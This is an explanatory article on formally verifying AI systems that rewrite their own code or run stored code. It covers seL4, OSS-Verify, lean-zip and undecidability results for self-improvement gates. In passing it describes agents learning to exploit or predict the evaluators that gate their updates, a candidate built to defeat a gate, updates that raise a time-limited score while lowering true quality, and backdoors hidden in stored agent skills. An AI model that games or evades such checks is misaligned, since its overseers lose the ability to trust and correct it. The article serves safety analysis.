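# Formal verification of AI systems that modify themselves or store code externally

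## What formal verification proves and what self-modification changes

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer program meets a specification, which is a precise statement of what the program must or must never do. A proof covers every input that the specification covers, while testing checks only the inputs that someone tries. Engineers use formal verification for operating-system kernels, compilers, cryptographic libraries and processor designs, where one rare fault can be expensive. Usually a person (lately often an AI agent) writes a proof about a finished program, and a small program called a proof checker confirms that each step follows from earlier ones.

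This approach assumes that the program does not change after the proof is finished. But an AI agent may edit its own source code, save a script to disk and run it a week later, or build the system that will replace it. A self-modifying system is one that changes the code, parameters or instructions that determine its later behaviour. According to a long-standing argument, such systems cannot be verified at all. Judging that argument requires knowing what a proof about a program establishes, which a very small program can illustrate.

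### A proof about a heater

A controller reads a temperature sensor in a water tank and switches a heater on or off. The specification is that the heater must be off whenever the water is at 80 degrees or above. The program is a loop:

```
repeat forever:
    r := sensor reading
    if r < 70 then heater := on
    else heater := off
```

The proof is about a model, a mathematical description of the machine and its surroundings, because nothing can be proved about a physical tank directly. In this model, the heater is off at the start, and only this program switches it. The sensor reports the true temperature. Each pass through the loop counts as a single instant, and between readings the water stays less than 10 degrees above the last reading. The processor carries out the four lines above and no others.

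The loop never ends, so watching it run cannot prove that it always behaves correctly. The usual tool is an invariant, which is a condition that is true at the start and that every step preserves, so it is always true. For the heater, a suitable invariant is "if the heater is on, the latest reading was below 70".

The heater is off at the start, and the condition restricts only a heater that is on, so it holds. Now suppose it holds before some pass through the loop. The program takes a new reading r. If r is below 70, the heater goes on, and the condition holds because the latest reading is below 70. If r is 70 or more, the heater goes off, and the condition holds because the heater is off. The program has no other branch, and neither the heater nor the latest reading changes between passes, so the invariant always holds.

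Whenever the heater is on, the latest reading was below 70 and the water is less than 10 degrees above that reading, so the water is below 80. The heater is therefore off whenever the water is at 80 or above, as the specification requires.

Proofs about real software often have this shape but are much longer. seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart), took about two person-years to build and twenty to verify, which *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) cites as the effort the method has traditionally required. That effort is falling. *Pre-QED* describes OSS-Verify, a project of the AI company Anthropic with Theorem, which supplied the formal model of the processor. An AI agent wrote proofs for 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries. The proofs typically run to about 600,000 lines, and people need to read almost none of it because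 an independent checker accepts or rejects the result.

### What the proof rests on

Although the heater proof is correct, the tank could still boil if the sensor stuck at 65 or the relay welded shut. A proof's trusted base is everything that must be right for its conclusion to hold in the real system, including hardware, software and assumptions. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, credits John Rushby with introducing the idea in computer security in 1981. The survey repeats a division of the trusted base into formal models of components (such as a model of a processor), components with no formal model (such as a linker or operating system), and the tools that check the proof. For the heater, these would be the assumption about 10 degrees, the relay, and the proof checker.

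seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions behind the kernel's proofs, including that about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code on ARM processors and roughly 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct, and that the hardware works as the model predicts. For some processors, the proofs no longer assume that the compiler is correct, because an automatic tool now verifies its output. Some devices, such as network cards, can write to memory without going through the processor, and the proofs assume that no such device overwrites the kernel. The project also acknowledges that its predictions fail if a cosmic ray alters memory. Either event could make the running program differ from the one that was verified, and a faulty driver is enough to cause the first.

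The April 2026 blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* shows how a trusted base can matter in practice. It describes lean-zip, a compression program that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean, a language for programs and proofs. The blogger had another AI agent attack the program with more than 105 million runs on malformed inputs. The agent found no memory faults in the verified code, but it did find a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the C++ support code on which every Lean program relies, and a crash in lean-zip's archive reader, for which nobody had proved any theorems. Both faults were in code that the proofs didn't cover, though this was only one program, attacked for a few days at most.

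The specification is another kind of weak point, because a checker can only compare a program with the one it is given. A controller that never switches the heater on meets the heater specification but leaves the water cold. *Trusting Computations* (2012) gives a similar example, a function meant to produce random numbers that satisfies its specification even though it returns the same number every time. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), an account of security software that AI coding agents wrote and proved, describes a less contrived case. In an implementation of the encryption scheme FrodoKEM, one routine packed two bits into each coefficient, which is correct only for the smallest version of the scheme. Every proof that the code was free of run-time errors succeeded, and only tests against known answers for the larger versions exposed the mistake.

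Lim and colleagues make the same criticism of OSS-Verify, which takes its specifications from existing test programs. They construct a small library whose test program opens a data stream, reads from it once and closes it. A proof that this sequence never crashes is correct, but it doesn't cover clients that read the stream in pieces, which the library allows. A client that reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream runs 16 bytes past the end. So there can be a gap between what a proof establishes and what people infer from it even when the program never changes. Self-modification adds another gap, and it helps to consider the two separately.

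### One program and all programs

The heater proof was written by hand for one program. A verifier is a procedure that takes a program and accepts or rejects it. A sound verifier never accepts a program that violates the specification, and a complete verifier never rejects a program that meets it. Either property is easy to achieve alone, because a verifier that rejects every program is sound and one that accepts every program is complete.

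A more useful verifier for heater controllers accepts a program if its text matches the four lines above, with any threshold up to 70, and rejects everything else. It always gives an answer, and it is sound because the proof above works unchanged for any lower threshold. It is incomplete because it rejects the safe controller that always keeps the heater off. Compilers for many ordinary programming languages similarly reject some harmless programs when they check types, in order to exclude a whole class of errors.

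No verifier, however well designed, can be sound and complete and also give an answer for every program. The reason goes back to Alan Turing's work in the 1930s. The halting problem is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops on that input. No algorithm solves it for all programs on an idealised computer with unlimited memory.

Suppose an algorithm H could always correctly determine whether a program halts on a given input. We could then write a program g that takes a program text x and uses H to check whether x halts when given its own text as input. If H returns "halts", g loops forever; if H returns "does not halt", g stops. When g runs on its own text, it does the opposite of what H returns, so H is wrong about g and no such H can exist.

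Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. Rice's theorem is that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. A property of behaviour depends only on what a program computes, not on how its code is written. It is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it.

To see why, suppose an algorithm D decided such a property. Assume that a program that loops forever and produces nothing lacks the property (if it has the property, the same argument works for the opposite property). Let b be a program that has the property. For any program a and input i, we can write a program t that runs a on i, discards the result, and then behaves exactly like b. If a halts on i, t behaves like b and has the property. If a never halts, t behaves like the empty loop and lacks the property. We could therefore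 use D to decide whether a halts on i, which no algorithm can do for every a and i.

The same construction works for heaters. Suppose a controller t runs some calculation with the heater off, then switches the heater on and leaves it on. This controller violates the specification if and only if the calculation ends. A verifier that judged every controller correctly would therefore have to solve the halting problem.

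None of this affects the proof about the four lines. Turing and Rice showed that no single procedure gets every program right, but a given program can still be proved safe, and people do this routinely. Some individual programs are hard to prove things about. One three-line program halves an even number and replaces an odd number n with 3n + 1, repeating until it reaches 1, and as of 2026 nobody knows whether it stops for every starting number. An engineer who needs a controller can avoid writing a program like that. However, a gate (a procedure that accepts or rejects each proposed modification of a system) has to deal with programs that its designer did not choose, and theorems about gates build on Rice's result.

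### Code as data

A program can change while it runs because nearly all computers are stored-program computers, which keep instructions and data in the same memory, both as numbers. The processor fetches the number at some address, carries it out as an instruction, and moves on to the next. Nothing in the number marks it as code. In the heater controller, the 70 may well be stored inside the machine instruction that compares it with the reading, and any instruction that can write to that address can change it to 90.

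Self-modifying code deliberately overwrites its own instructions, or writes new ones into memory and jumps to them. IBM's SSEC could alter its instructions in 1948, and early programmers used self-modification to save memory. The practice is still common. The Linux kernel rewrites parts of itself during start-up to suit the processor it finds. Web browsers rely on just-in-time compilation. While a page's script is running, the browser translates the parts that run most often into machine instructions that did not exist when the browser was released, stores them in memory and runs them.

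A program's behaviour can also change while its machine code stays the same. An interpreter reads other programs as data and carries them out, which is how Python usually runs. If the heater controller were a small interpreter that read its switching rule from a file, anyone with access to the file could change what the heater does without changing the controller's machine code. External code storage means keeping executable instructions outside the verified program text and running them later. Neural networks raise a related difficulty because their arithmetic code is fixed, but most of what the system does depends on the billions of numerical parameters that the code reads.

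If something changes the heater's 70 to 90, the new program switches the heater on at a reading of 85, which violates the specification. The theorem about the old program is still true, but it no longer applies to the tank, because its model included the assumption that the processor runs only the original four lines. A change from 70 to 60 would have been harmless, but the original theorem does not establish that. Proving it requires the more general argument about lower thresholds.

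One response is to prove everything again after each change. In OSS-Verify, when the agent finds a bug, it patches the library, the pipeline generates a new specification for the patched program, and the agent starts a new proof. Lim and colleagues add that the project penalises patches, to discourage the agent from rewriting a program so that it trivially cannot crash. This works because the patched library is not yet in use, so there is time for a new proof. A controller that overwrites its own threshold while the water is heating has no such pause unless someone builds one in. Logics for self-modifying code instead treat the program text as part of the state that each step may alter. In both cases, the question is what anyone can prove in advance about all the texts that the memory may come to hold.

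## How a verified program can come to run code its proof never covered

Keeping a verified program in read-only memory prevents changes to its text. This is not enough to safeguard an interpreter, because its behaviour also depends on instructions it reads from elsewhere.

### The external-storage argument

This gap is the basis of an argument that external code storage defeats verification:

1. A proof about a program covers a fixed text.
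2. The system can bring in other text and run it.
3. The system's behaviour then depends on that other text.
4. So the proof no longer covers the system's behaviour.

This wording is a reconstruction from several works that contain parts of the argument. Yampolskiy (2015) makes the claim about fixed texts in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, a survey of self-improving software. He writes that proofs of safety "only apply to particular source code", so they must be redone whenever the code changes, which happens many times in such software. Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, makes the same point about AI agents. He adds that the burden is heaviest for a system that learns, because the proof must allow for every history of inputs the system might receive. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of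 AI*, quotes a similar passage that gives the need to prove every version of the code as one reason to doubt that manual proof is feasible.

The part about storage has less support. In 2015 Yampolskiy wrote that any external memory a system can write to becomes part of the system, so a model of the system has to include it. But he was discussing a system that tries to model itself. Such a system needs all its memory to hold the model, and any memory it adds for this purpose must also be modelled, so the model is never complete. An outside verifier also has to include the store in its model, but it avoids this regress because its own memory is not part of the system it is modelling.

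Some people draw a much stronger conclusion from self-modification, that no AI can be reliably friendly to humans because a sufficiently powerful one could rewrite its source code and break any constraint. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, describes this as a common reaction in a passage that Yampolskiy reproduces in the 2020 paper. Yudkowsky replies that this is a claim about every possible design, so a single counterexample would refute it.

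The four-step argument shows only that a proof about certain texts does not cover behaviour that depends on others. Some proofs, like the one for the original heater, cover a single text, but the argument about lower thresholds covered a whole family of controllers. Behaviour outside a proof may still be safe, and it may still be possible to prove things about the program and its store together. Jilk says his results leave manual proof possible, and gives the example of an agent that never acts, which easily satisfies any rule about its actions. Yampolskiy suspects that proving a slightly modified program safe may be easier than starting on a new one.

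### Three routes for new code

A system can rewrite code in its own memory, load code from a store, or place code on another machine. The prover must model something different in each case.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that programs that rewrite their own code are less predictable, which can make errors harder to find. The rewriting need not change what the program computes. According to Yampolskiy, programmers typically use it to disguise code, either to prevent copying or to hide a virus from detection software. Rewriting can also happen by accident. If a program copies a long message into a memory area that is too small, the excess may overwrite neighbouring instructions with code supplied by the message's author. To rule out such changes, a prover has to model every write that could reach the program's instructions. An engineer can also detect them afterwards by comparing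 the instructions in memory with the original copy.

Comparing a program with its verified text finds no difference when the program loads code from a file, a database or a skill library (a collection of scripts or written procedures that an AI agent saves for reuse). The verified text stays identical while the material it reads changes. The prover has to model what the store may contain, which can be hard even to determine. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites work by Ying and colleagues on backdoors, meaning hidden harmful behaviour, in stored skills. Deleting the records from which an agent derived a harmful skill can leave the skill in place.

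A program can also send code to a second machine, which runs it. The first machine's instructions and files may stay the same, and a model of that machine doesn't include the second machine's processor. Jilk raises a version of this problem in which an agent causes harm indirectly by building a badly behaved successor, so rules about the agent's actions have to cover what it builds. Developers of current agents isolate them because of this risk. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), which presents coding agents that edit their own source code, warns that access to production systems or to writable storage outside the agents' containers could let unintended changes spread in ways that are hard to audit or reverse.

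### The heater with a store

The second route needs only a small change to the heater controller. Suppose the manufacturer wants to be able to adjust the switching rule later, so the controller looks it up in a store on every pass:

```
repeat forever:
    r := sensor reading
    f := function now in the store
    if f(r) = on then heater := on
    else heater := off
```

On the day of installation, the store holds a function that returns "on" for readings below 70 and "off" for all others. The controller behaves exactly as before, but it is now an interpreter.

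The old invariant was "if the heater is on, the latest reading was below 70". Suppose it holds before a pass through the loop. The controller takes a new reading r and fetches f. If f(r) is anything other than "on", the heater goes off and the invariant holds. If f(r) is "on", the heater goes on, and the proof must show that r is below 70. The test `r < 70` established this in the original program, but the new program has no such test, and nothing else in its text connects f(r) with r.

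To complete the proof, let S be the set of all functions that the store might hold at any time while the controller runs. The old argument works again if the following condition is true:

**for every function f in S, and every reading r of 70 or more, f(r) = off.**

The claim therefore now covers everything the store could contain, rather than one rule. If anyone can put any function there, S includes the function that returns "on" for every reading. With that function in place, a reading of 85 switches the heater on, which violates the specification. The claim "this controller is safe whatever the store contains" is therefore false, so no improvement in proof technique could make it provable.

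This difficulty is distinct from undecidability, because it arises even when every function is easy to check. Suppose the sensor reports whole degrees from 0 to 99, and a function is a table with an "on" or "off" entry for each of the hundred readings. There are 2¹⁰⁰ such tables. The condition requires "off" in the thirty entries from 70 to 99 and leaves the other seventy free, so 2⁷⁰ tables satisfy it, or about one in a billion. Anyone can check a given table by looking at thirty entries, but the universal claim fails because nearly all the tables break the condition.

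If the store holds programs instead of tables, judging them is harder, and by Rice's theorem no procedure can correctly judge the behavior of every possible program. Stored programs can also violate other assumptions in the model. The heater proof treated each pass through the loop as a single instant, which is reasonable when a pass only compares two numbers, but a stored program might never return an answer. If it got stuck after a reading of 65 with the heater already on, the controller would take no further readings and the water would keep heating. A stored program that had all the controller's permissions could also switch the heater directly or overwrite the loop.

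This is why, on Jilk's account, learning systems make the proof so much harder. If the controller wrote its own switching rules from experience, S would contain every rule that any history of readings could lead it to write. The safety claim can become true again if something restricts what the store contains, such as a check on each function before it runs, or restricts what a stored function can do.

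### A proof that fails and a proof that misleads

Suppose an engineer includes the store in the model and lets it hold any function. The proof stops at the branch where f(r) is "on". A proof assistant, a program that helps people construct proofs and checks each step, would show that the engineer still has to prove that r is below 70 whenever f(r) is "on". Without that proof, there are no grounds for calling the controller verified, but the engineer does know which condition is missing.

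A second engineer looks in the store, finds the function that the manufacturer put there, and writes it into the model as a fixed part of the program. The model is now equivalent to the original four-line controller, and the checker accepts the proof. The theorem holds for a controller whose store never changes. If somebody later replaces the function, the proof is still valid but doesn't cover the new function, so the water may boil.

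Only the second case misleads anyone. The external-storage argument applies to it, but the fault is in the choice of model. The model assumes that the store never changes, just as another might assume that a sensor reports the true temperature, and this assumption belongs in the trusted base. If it were on a published list of assumptions, like the one for seL4, readers could ask who can write to the store, but an engineer who had never thought of the store as code would not have listed it.

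Verifiers may also be tempted, for practical reasons, to leave a store out of their model or to model it too narrowly. Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, quotes Sanjit Seshia and colleagues, who study AI verification. They doubt that anyone can always identify which features of an AI system's surroundings to model. They also warn that a model that allows too many possibilities is likely to produce so many spurious bug reports that verification becomes useless in practice.

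The heater's store shows both problems. If the model allows the store to hold any function, the verifier reports the always-on function as a fault, although perhaps nobody would ever install it. If the model fixes the store's contents, the verifier no longer reports that fault, but it also gives no warning about functions that somebody might really install. A useful model has to fall between these extremes, so its designer must decide which contents can actually occur. That may be manageable for a heater whose manufacturer issues one update a year, but it is much harder for an agent that writes its own scripts every day.

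### Why a full proof excludes injected code

A proof that a system meets almost any useful specification also shows that attackers cannot make it run code of their choice, even if the specification never mentions attackers. Specialists in formal verification have known this for some time.

Suppose a proof shows that a system meets its specification on every run and every input, including hostile inputs, in a model that represents how instructions get into memory. If the specification forbids at least one behaviour the machine is capable of, the proof also rules out the injection of arbitrary code. An attacker who could inject arbitrary code could choose code that produces the forbidden behaviour, and that run would contradict the proof.

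Proving even a very modest specification can rule out attacks that install arbitrary code. For example, if an internet service that adds positive numbers is proved to give only positive answers, an attacker cannot install arbitrary code on it, because that code could return zero. Similarly, if the heater controller received its threshold in messages over a network, and a malformed message could replace the loop with an instruction to leave the heater on, a proof of the 80-degree specification could not succeed until somebody fixed the fault.

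A specification of what a system must do covers attack techniques that nobody has yet invented, provided that they work through parts of the machine that the formal model describes. A specification that named each technique would always be out of date, because nobody can list every method of attack in advance. After programmers introduced defences against the early buffer-overflow attacks, for example, attackers turned to techniques such as return-oriented programming, which strings together fragments of a program's own code to produce behaviour that its programmers never intended.

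That proviso is serious. The proofs about lean-zip's compression code did not exclude the buffer overflow in its supporting software, because the overflow was outside the model. The argument also applies only to attackers who can run arbitrary code. A flaw that only let someone keep the heater off would not violate the specification, so the proof would not exclude it.

The same reasoning applies to code that a system loads on purpose. If the heater's store can hold any function, the system can be made to switch the heater on at 85 degrees, so no correct proof of the specification can exist for a model that includes the store. If a developer claims to have both a full proof and an unrestricted store, either the model leaves out the store or the specification forbids nothing that stored code could do. In both cases, the stored code does nothing that a proof covering the store had ruled out.

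### A fixed language model with an external memory

Some people hope to avoid the difficulty because real machines are finite. A language model has fixed parameters and a maximum input length, so in principle one could check its output for every possible input. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) propose building AI systems from a finite set of operations already proved to be aligned, and requiring that the systems always halt. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) interprets their position as essentially that a finite machine that always halts can be checked exhaustively. He objects that checking one finite configuration does not cover the one self-modification produces next.

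*Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) shows how easily a finite component can become part of an unbounded system. A deterministic language model with a maximum input length is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed, finite number of states. No finite automaton, however large, can perform every computation. Schuurmans connected such a model, Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B, to an external memory that it could read and write.

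The memory is a simple dictionary that stores pieces of text under names. One entry, called `op`, holds the next instruction, which is a prompt for the language model. The system repeats a short cycle:

1. It fetches the prompt stored in `op` and inserts any values from memory that the prompt refers to.
2. It sends the prompt to the language model.
3. It searches the model's output for assignments such as "set this entry to 1" and carries them out in memory. One of them may put a new prompt in `op`.
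4. It stops if `op` contains the word "halt", and otherwise starts again.

The code that connects the model to the memory does only simple pattern matching and arithmetic, which a finite automaton could do. Schuurmans restricted this code so that it could not be the source of the system's computing power.

With the right prompts, the system can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has a finite controller that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one square at a time. A universal Turing machine can carry out any computation that any other Turing machine can, if its tape starts with a suitable description of the task. Schuurmans used a very small universal machine called U₁₅,₂, which has fifteen states and two symbols, and wrote one prompt for each state. The prompt for state A leads the model to leave the current symbol unchanged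 and move one square to the right. The model then fetches the prompt for state B if the symbol was 0, or the prompt for A again if it was 1.

Schuurmans argued by induction that the imitation is exact. If the memory matches the Turing machine's tape, position and state before a cycle, and the language model answers correctly, it still matches afterwards. That left only the model's answers to check. Fifteen states and two symbols make 30 combinations, but one state does the same thing for either symbol, so there were 29 distinct prompts. Schuurmans ran all 29 with the model set to always give its most probable output, and every answer was correct. However, the behaviour was brittle. Some other language models failed, and he could not get reliable answers to conditionals with an "else" branch.

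The language model's parameters did not change. Even a complete and correct table of its answers would not determine what the whole system computes, because that also depends on the external memory. An argument that a system can be checked exhaustively because it is finite has to count the memory as well as the model.

Schuurmans's proof shows that a system can be verified even though it loads its next instruction from a store. The proof covers runs of any length after only 29 checks because it relies on the invariant that `op` can only contain one of the fifteen prompts or the word "halt". The halting problem still applies to this system, but one can prove that every cycle follows the rules of U₁₅,₂ without being able to predict where those rules will lead.

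The universality result also requires unlimited memory, but every real store has a limit. If the limit is fixed, the model and its store are again a finite machine, and one could in principle decide whether it halts by running it until it either halts or repeats an earlier state. This rarely helps in practice, because even a one-kilobyte store has 2⁸¹⁹² possible contents, a number with more than two thousand digits. And if a system can obtain more storage while it runs, the limit may not be known when somebody writes the proof.

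Removing the external store does not necessarily restore a limit either. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) reports that a language model can simulate a universal Turing machine without outside help if its chain of thought, the intermediate text it generates before an answer, can grow without bound. With or without the store, a requirement to halt, like the one Melo and colleagues propose, would have to apply to the whole process. In Schuurmans's system, each call to the language model ends, but the loop around those calls can run forever.

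## What the undecidability arguments prove and assume

Several papers use computability theory to argue that no automatic gate can always correctly decide which modifications of a system to accept. One concludes that nobody can certify lasting safety until a system's behaviour has stopped changing. The theorems rest on assumptions that designers can sometimes avoid, and some of the papers' conclusions are stronger than their theorems support.

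### A candidate that is good only if the gate rejects it

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, model an agent as a program p and a proposed replacement as another program q. A gate V reads the text of both programs and must always either accept or reject q. In practice, V might be a test suite, an automated code reviewer or a reward model (a model trained to score outputs). A score J represents how good each program really is, and q is an improvement if J(q) is greater than J(p). J may be uncomputable, because a program's quality can depend on everything it would ever do.

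The specification here is that the candidate program q must improve on the current program p. A sound gate never accepts a candidate that is no better than p, and a complete gate never rejects one that is better. Moser and colleagues prove that no gate can be both, even for a very simple score. A program scores 1 if it stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the current program p just outputs 0, so it scores 0. The candidate q is this program:

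```
run the gate V on the pair (p, q)
if V accepts q, output 0
if V rejects q, output 1
```

V always gives an answer, so it either accepts or rejects q. If V accepts q, then q outputs 0 and is not an improvement, so V is not sound. If V rejects q, then q outputs 1 and is an improvement, so V is not complete.

The text of q can refer to q itself because of Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem. By this theorem, for any computable procedure f that turns one program text into another, there is a program e that computes exactly what f(e) computes. In this case, f turns a text e into a program that runs V on (p, e) and then outputs 0 or 1 as above. There is therefore a program q that behaves exactly like f(q), which is the candidate we need.

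Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this first result is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, since "scores higher than p" is a non-trivial property of behaviour once p is fixed. The proof works for any score that depends only on what a program computes, as long as some program scores higher than another. What the proof adds to Rice's theorem is an explicit method for defeating a given gate, which they compare to agents that learn to exploit their evaluators. They also formalize their main theorems in Lean, though this cannot show that their definitions describe real agents well.

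A cautious gate gives up little useful behaviour in this example. If V rejects q, then q behaves just like a one-line program that outputs 1, and V may well accept that simpler version.

### Searching, flipping coins and hiding the gate

Moser and colleagues show that it is also impossible, in general, to find an improvement whenever the available proposals include one. A system that could do this might not need a verdict on every candidate. They consider a searcher, a procedure that receives p and the code of a proposal generator and must either return an improvement from the generator's list or report that it found none.

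The generator that defeats a given searcher puts one special candidate q at the top of its list and fills every other place with copies of p. When q runs, it first runs the searcher on this same generator, then outputs 0 if the searcher chose q and 1 otherwise. A searcher that chooses q therefore gets a program that scores 0. One that chooses a copy of p gets no improvement, and one that reports nothing misses q, which is now a real improvement. Reading the generator's code in advance does not help. This loss is more serious than the previous one because the list contains no plainer program with the same behaviour as q.

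Randomness doesn't make such a gate possible either. Suppose a gate flips coins, accepts every real improvement with probability at least 2/3, and accepts anything else with probability at most 1/3. If it halts on every sequence of flips, only finitely many sequences matter for a given pair of programs. A deterministic program could then try them all, compute the exact probability of acceptance, and accept if that probability is at least 1/2. That program would be a sound and complete gate, which cannot exist.

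A developer could also hide the gate's code to stop anyone from writing the candidate that defeats it. Moser and colleagues reply that the bad candidate exists whether or not anyone can find it, and that a proposer can learn to predict a hidden gate from its past decisions. They suggest that the self-referential construction is blocked if the proposer has no feedback from the gate and cannot model it. Those restrictions prevent a deliberate attack, but they don't make a perfect gate possible, because a generator that lists every possible program in order of length needs no information about the gate to include the candidate that the gate gets wrong.

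The theorems cover only procedures that a computer can carry out from start to finish, so they place no limit on a gate that consults a person. But they also give no reason to think the person will judge correctly.

### What time limits restore

The guarantees hold again if the score depends only on what a program does within a fixed time. Moser and colleagues define a bounded score that is 1 if a program outputs 1 within T steps and 0 otherwise. They also limit the number of proposals and the time allowed for generating each one. A searcher can then run the current program and each candidate for T steps, and return the first candidate that scores higher than the current program. This search always finishes, and any candidate it returns raises the bounded score. If every proposal arrives in time, the search also finds an improvement whenever the proposals include one.

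The self-referential candidate no longer works. To contradict the searcher, it has to run the searcher to the end. But the searcher spends up to T steps on each candidate and more than T steps overall, so the candidate runs out of time and scores 0. The limits can differ between programs, as long as the searcher can calculate them before it starts.

A similar result holds for agents that interact with an environment, under stricter conditions. The environment must have finitely many actions and observations, its probabilities and rewards must be computable fractions, and both the number of moves and the agent's computation at each move must be limited. The searcher can then calculate the expected reward exactly by following every possible course of events. This calculation always ends, but it may take too long to be practical. If each move can produce any of ten observations, an episode of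 100 moves has up to 10¹⁰⁰ possible courses.

Current agents already use timeouts and finite numbers of candidates, so they mostly fall within this bounded setting. Developers can guarantee a higher bounded score there, but that may not be what they want.

### Ten tasks, five updates

Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that each raise the bounded score and lower the true one. Suppose an agent faces ten tasks and the gate allows T steps for each. The true score counts the tasks the agent would eventually get right, and the bounded score counts those it gets right within T steps. The original program solves all ten tasks but idles for T + 1 steps before giving each answer, so its true score is 10 and its bounded score is 0.

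Each update makes the program fast on one more task and wrong on another:

| Version | Right and fast | Right but slow | Wrong | Bounded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The gate accepts all five updates because it measures a gain of one task at every step. It cannot detect that a slow correct answer has become a wrong one that arrives in time, because it cuts off the slow answer at the time limit and gives no point for either. No program in the series refers to itself or is designed to deceive the gate, and the gate is sound and complete for the specification it was given.

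The example shows why repeated checks can fail to protect the true score, which is what people care about. Each check establishes only that an update raised the bounded score, so the five checks together establish that the last version has a higher bounded score than the first, but not a higher true score. An evaluation with a longer time limit would reveal the problem, and Moser and colleagues recommend running one from time to time. They leave open how fast the true score could fall if the proposer adapted to the schedule. The series is invented, so it doesn't show how often real agents drift in this way.

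### Demanding a proof

A gate can avoid false acceptances by requiring each candidate to come with a proof that it is an improvement. Checking a finite proof always ends, and the gate is sound if the proof system proves only true statements. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, for example, is a design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial.

Moser and colleagues point out that such a gate must miss infinitely many real improvements, because a computer can list every pair of programs that the gate would accept, but no computer can list every real improvement. A computer can list the accepted pairs by generating all possible proofs in order of length and checking each one.

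The simple score shows why. If q is a program that outputs 1, then replacing p with q is an improvement if and only if p fails to output 1. A complete list of improvements would therefore eventually include every program that fails to output 1, paired with q. We can already list the programs that do output 1 by running all programs in parallel and recording each success. With both lists, we could determine whether any program outputs 1 by waiting to see which list it appears on. That would solve the halting problem, so no program can produce a complete list of improvements. The gate's list must omit infinitely many real improvements, because if it omitted only finitely many, we could add those to the listing program by hand and complete the list.

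With this score, the missing proofs are about the current program, p. If p is known to output 0, a record of any better candidate running and producing 1 proves that the candidate is better. A proof can be missing when p runs forever without producing output and nobody can prove that it never will.

For a safety specification, the missing proofs can be about the candidate instead. The heater controller that waits for a calculation to end before switching on is safe only if the calculation never ends. Some calculations never end even though the gate's proof system cannot prove it, so the gate rejects a controller that would have kept the heater off forever. That controller is safe but useless, because it never heats the water. The theorem establishes that the gate rejects infinitely many programs that meet the specification, but it leaves open whether any of them would be useful.

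Another option is to let the gate run without a time limit. If p is known to output 0, the gate can run the candidate and accept it once it outputs 1. This gate makes no false acceptances and eventually accepts every real improvement, but it may never respond to other candidates. The self-referential q does not make it err, because the gate and q run each other forever, so q never outputs anything and the gate never accepts it. An engineer who cannot wait indefinitely would add a time limit and reject any candidate not accepted by then, which makes the gate always respond but leaves it incomplete.

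### One update rule and every program

Moser and colleagues say that their theorems do not rule out useful gates in restricted settings. Gumbau Mezquita draws a stronger conclusion in a June 2026 preprint. He argues that an algorithm can certify a system's continued safety only if the system's behaviour has stopped changing, and that such a system is no longer general.

He models self-modification as a computable rule Φ that turns the text of any program x into the text of its next version, Φ(x). A system's history is a starting program followed by the results of applying Φ repeatedly. Safety is a property of what a program computes. A program that never produces any output counts as unsafe, and the rule must leave it unsafe. The rule must also depend only on what the old version computes, not on how its code is written. Finally, the rule must be disruptive, meaning that it turns at least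 one safe program into an unsafe one.

Under these conditions, Gumbau Mezquita proves that no algorithm can decide, for every program x, whether the update preserves its safety status, meaning that x and Φ(x) are either both safe or both unsafe. This property depends only on what the program computes, and it holds for some programs but not others, so Rice's theorem applies.

The theorem fixes one update rule and covers every possible program, whereas a real system has one starting program and one history. The lack of an algorithm that gives the right answer for every program doesn't imply that nobody can prove anything about this particular history, just as Rice's theorem did not prevent a proof about the four-line heater controller. But a corollary in the preprint makes this inference when it states that, for a single history, lasting safety can be certified only if the behaviour eventually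 stops changing.

A simple counter tests this claim. Version 0 of a program outputs 0, and each update produces a version that outputs one more than the last. The specification is that no version may output a negative number. Version 0 satisfies it, and if one version does, so does the next, because its output is larger. By induction, every version satisfies the specification, although no two versions behave alike. The proof covers infinitely many versions, and someone could write it when only version 0 exists.

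Adding 1 never turns a safe program into an unsafe one, so this counter's rule is not disruptive and the theorem itself does not cover it. The corollary could be read as applying only to dangerous rules, so the next example is a rule that sometimes does harm. If the old version outputs an even number v, the new version outputs v + 2. If the old version outputs an odd number, the new version outputs −1. If the old version never outputs anything, neither does the new one.

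This rule meets every condition of the theorem. It turns the safe program that outputs 1 into an unsafe program that outputs −1. No algorithm can decide for every program whether the update preserves its status, because that would require deciding whether an arbitrary program ever outputs a positive odd number. But a system that starts at 0 outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. The invariant "the output is even and not negative" is true at the start and every update preserves it, which is a short proof that the system is safe forever even though it never stops changing. The corollary is therefore false as stated.

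Another claim in the corollary is that no algorithm can decide whether the next version will be safe, even given that the current version is safe. One of the preprint's examples contradicts this. In it, a program is safe if it gives an answer for every input, and the update keeps the answer for input 0 and deletes all the others, so every safe program becomes unsafe after one update. An algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is therefore right whenever the current version is safe.

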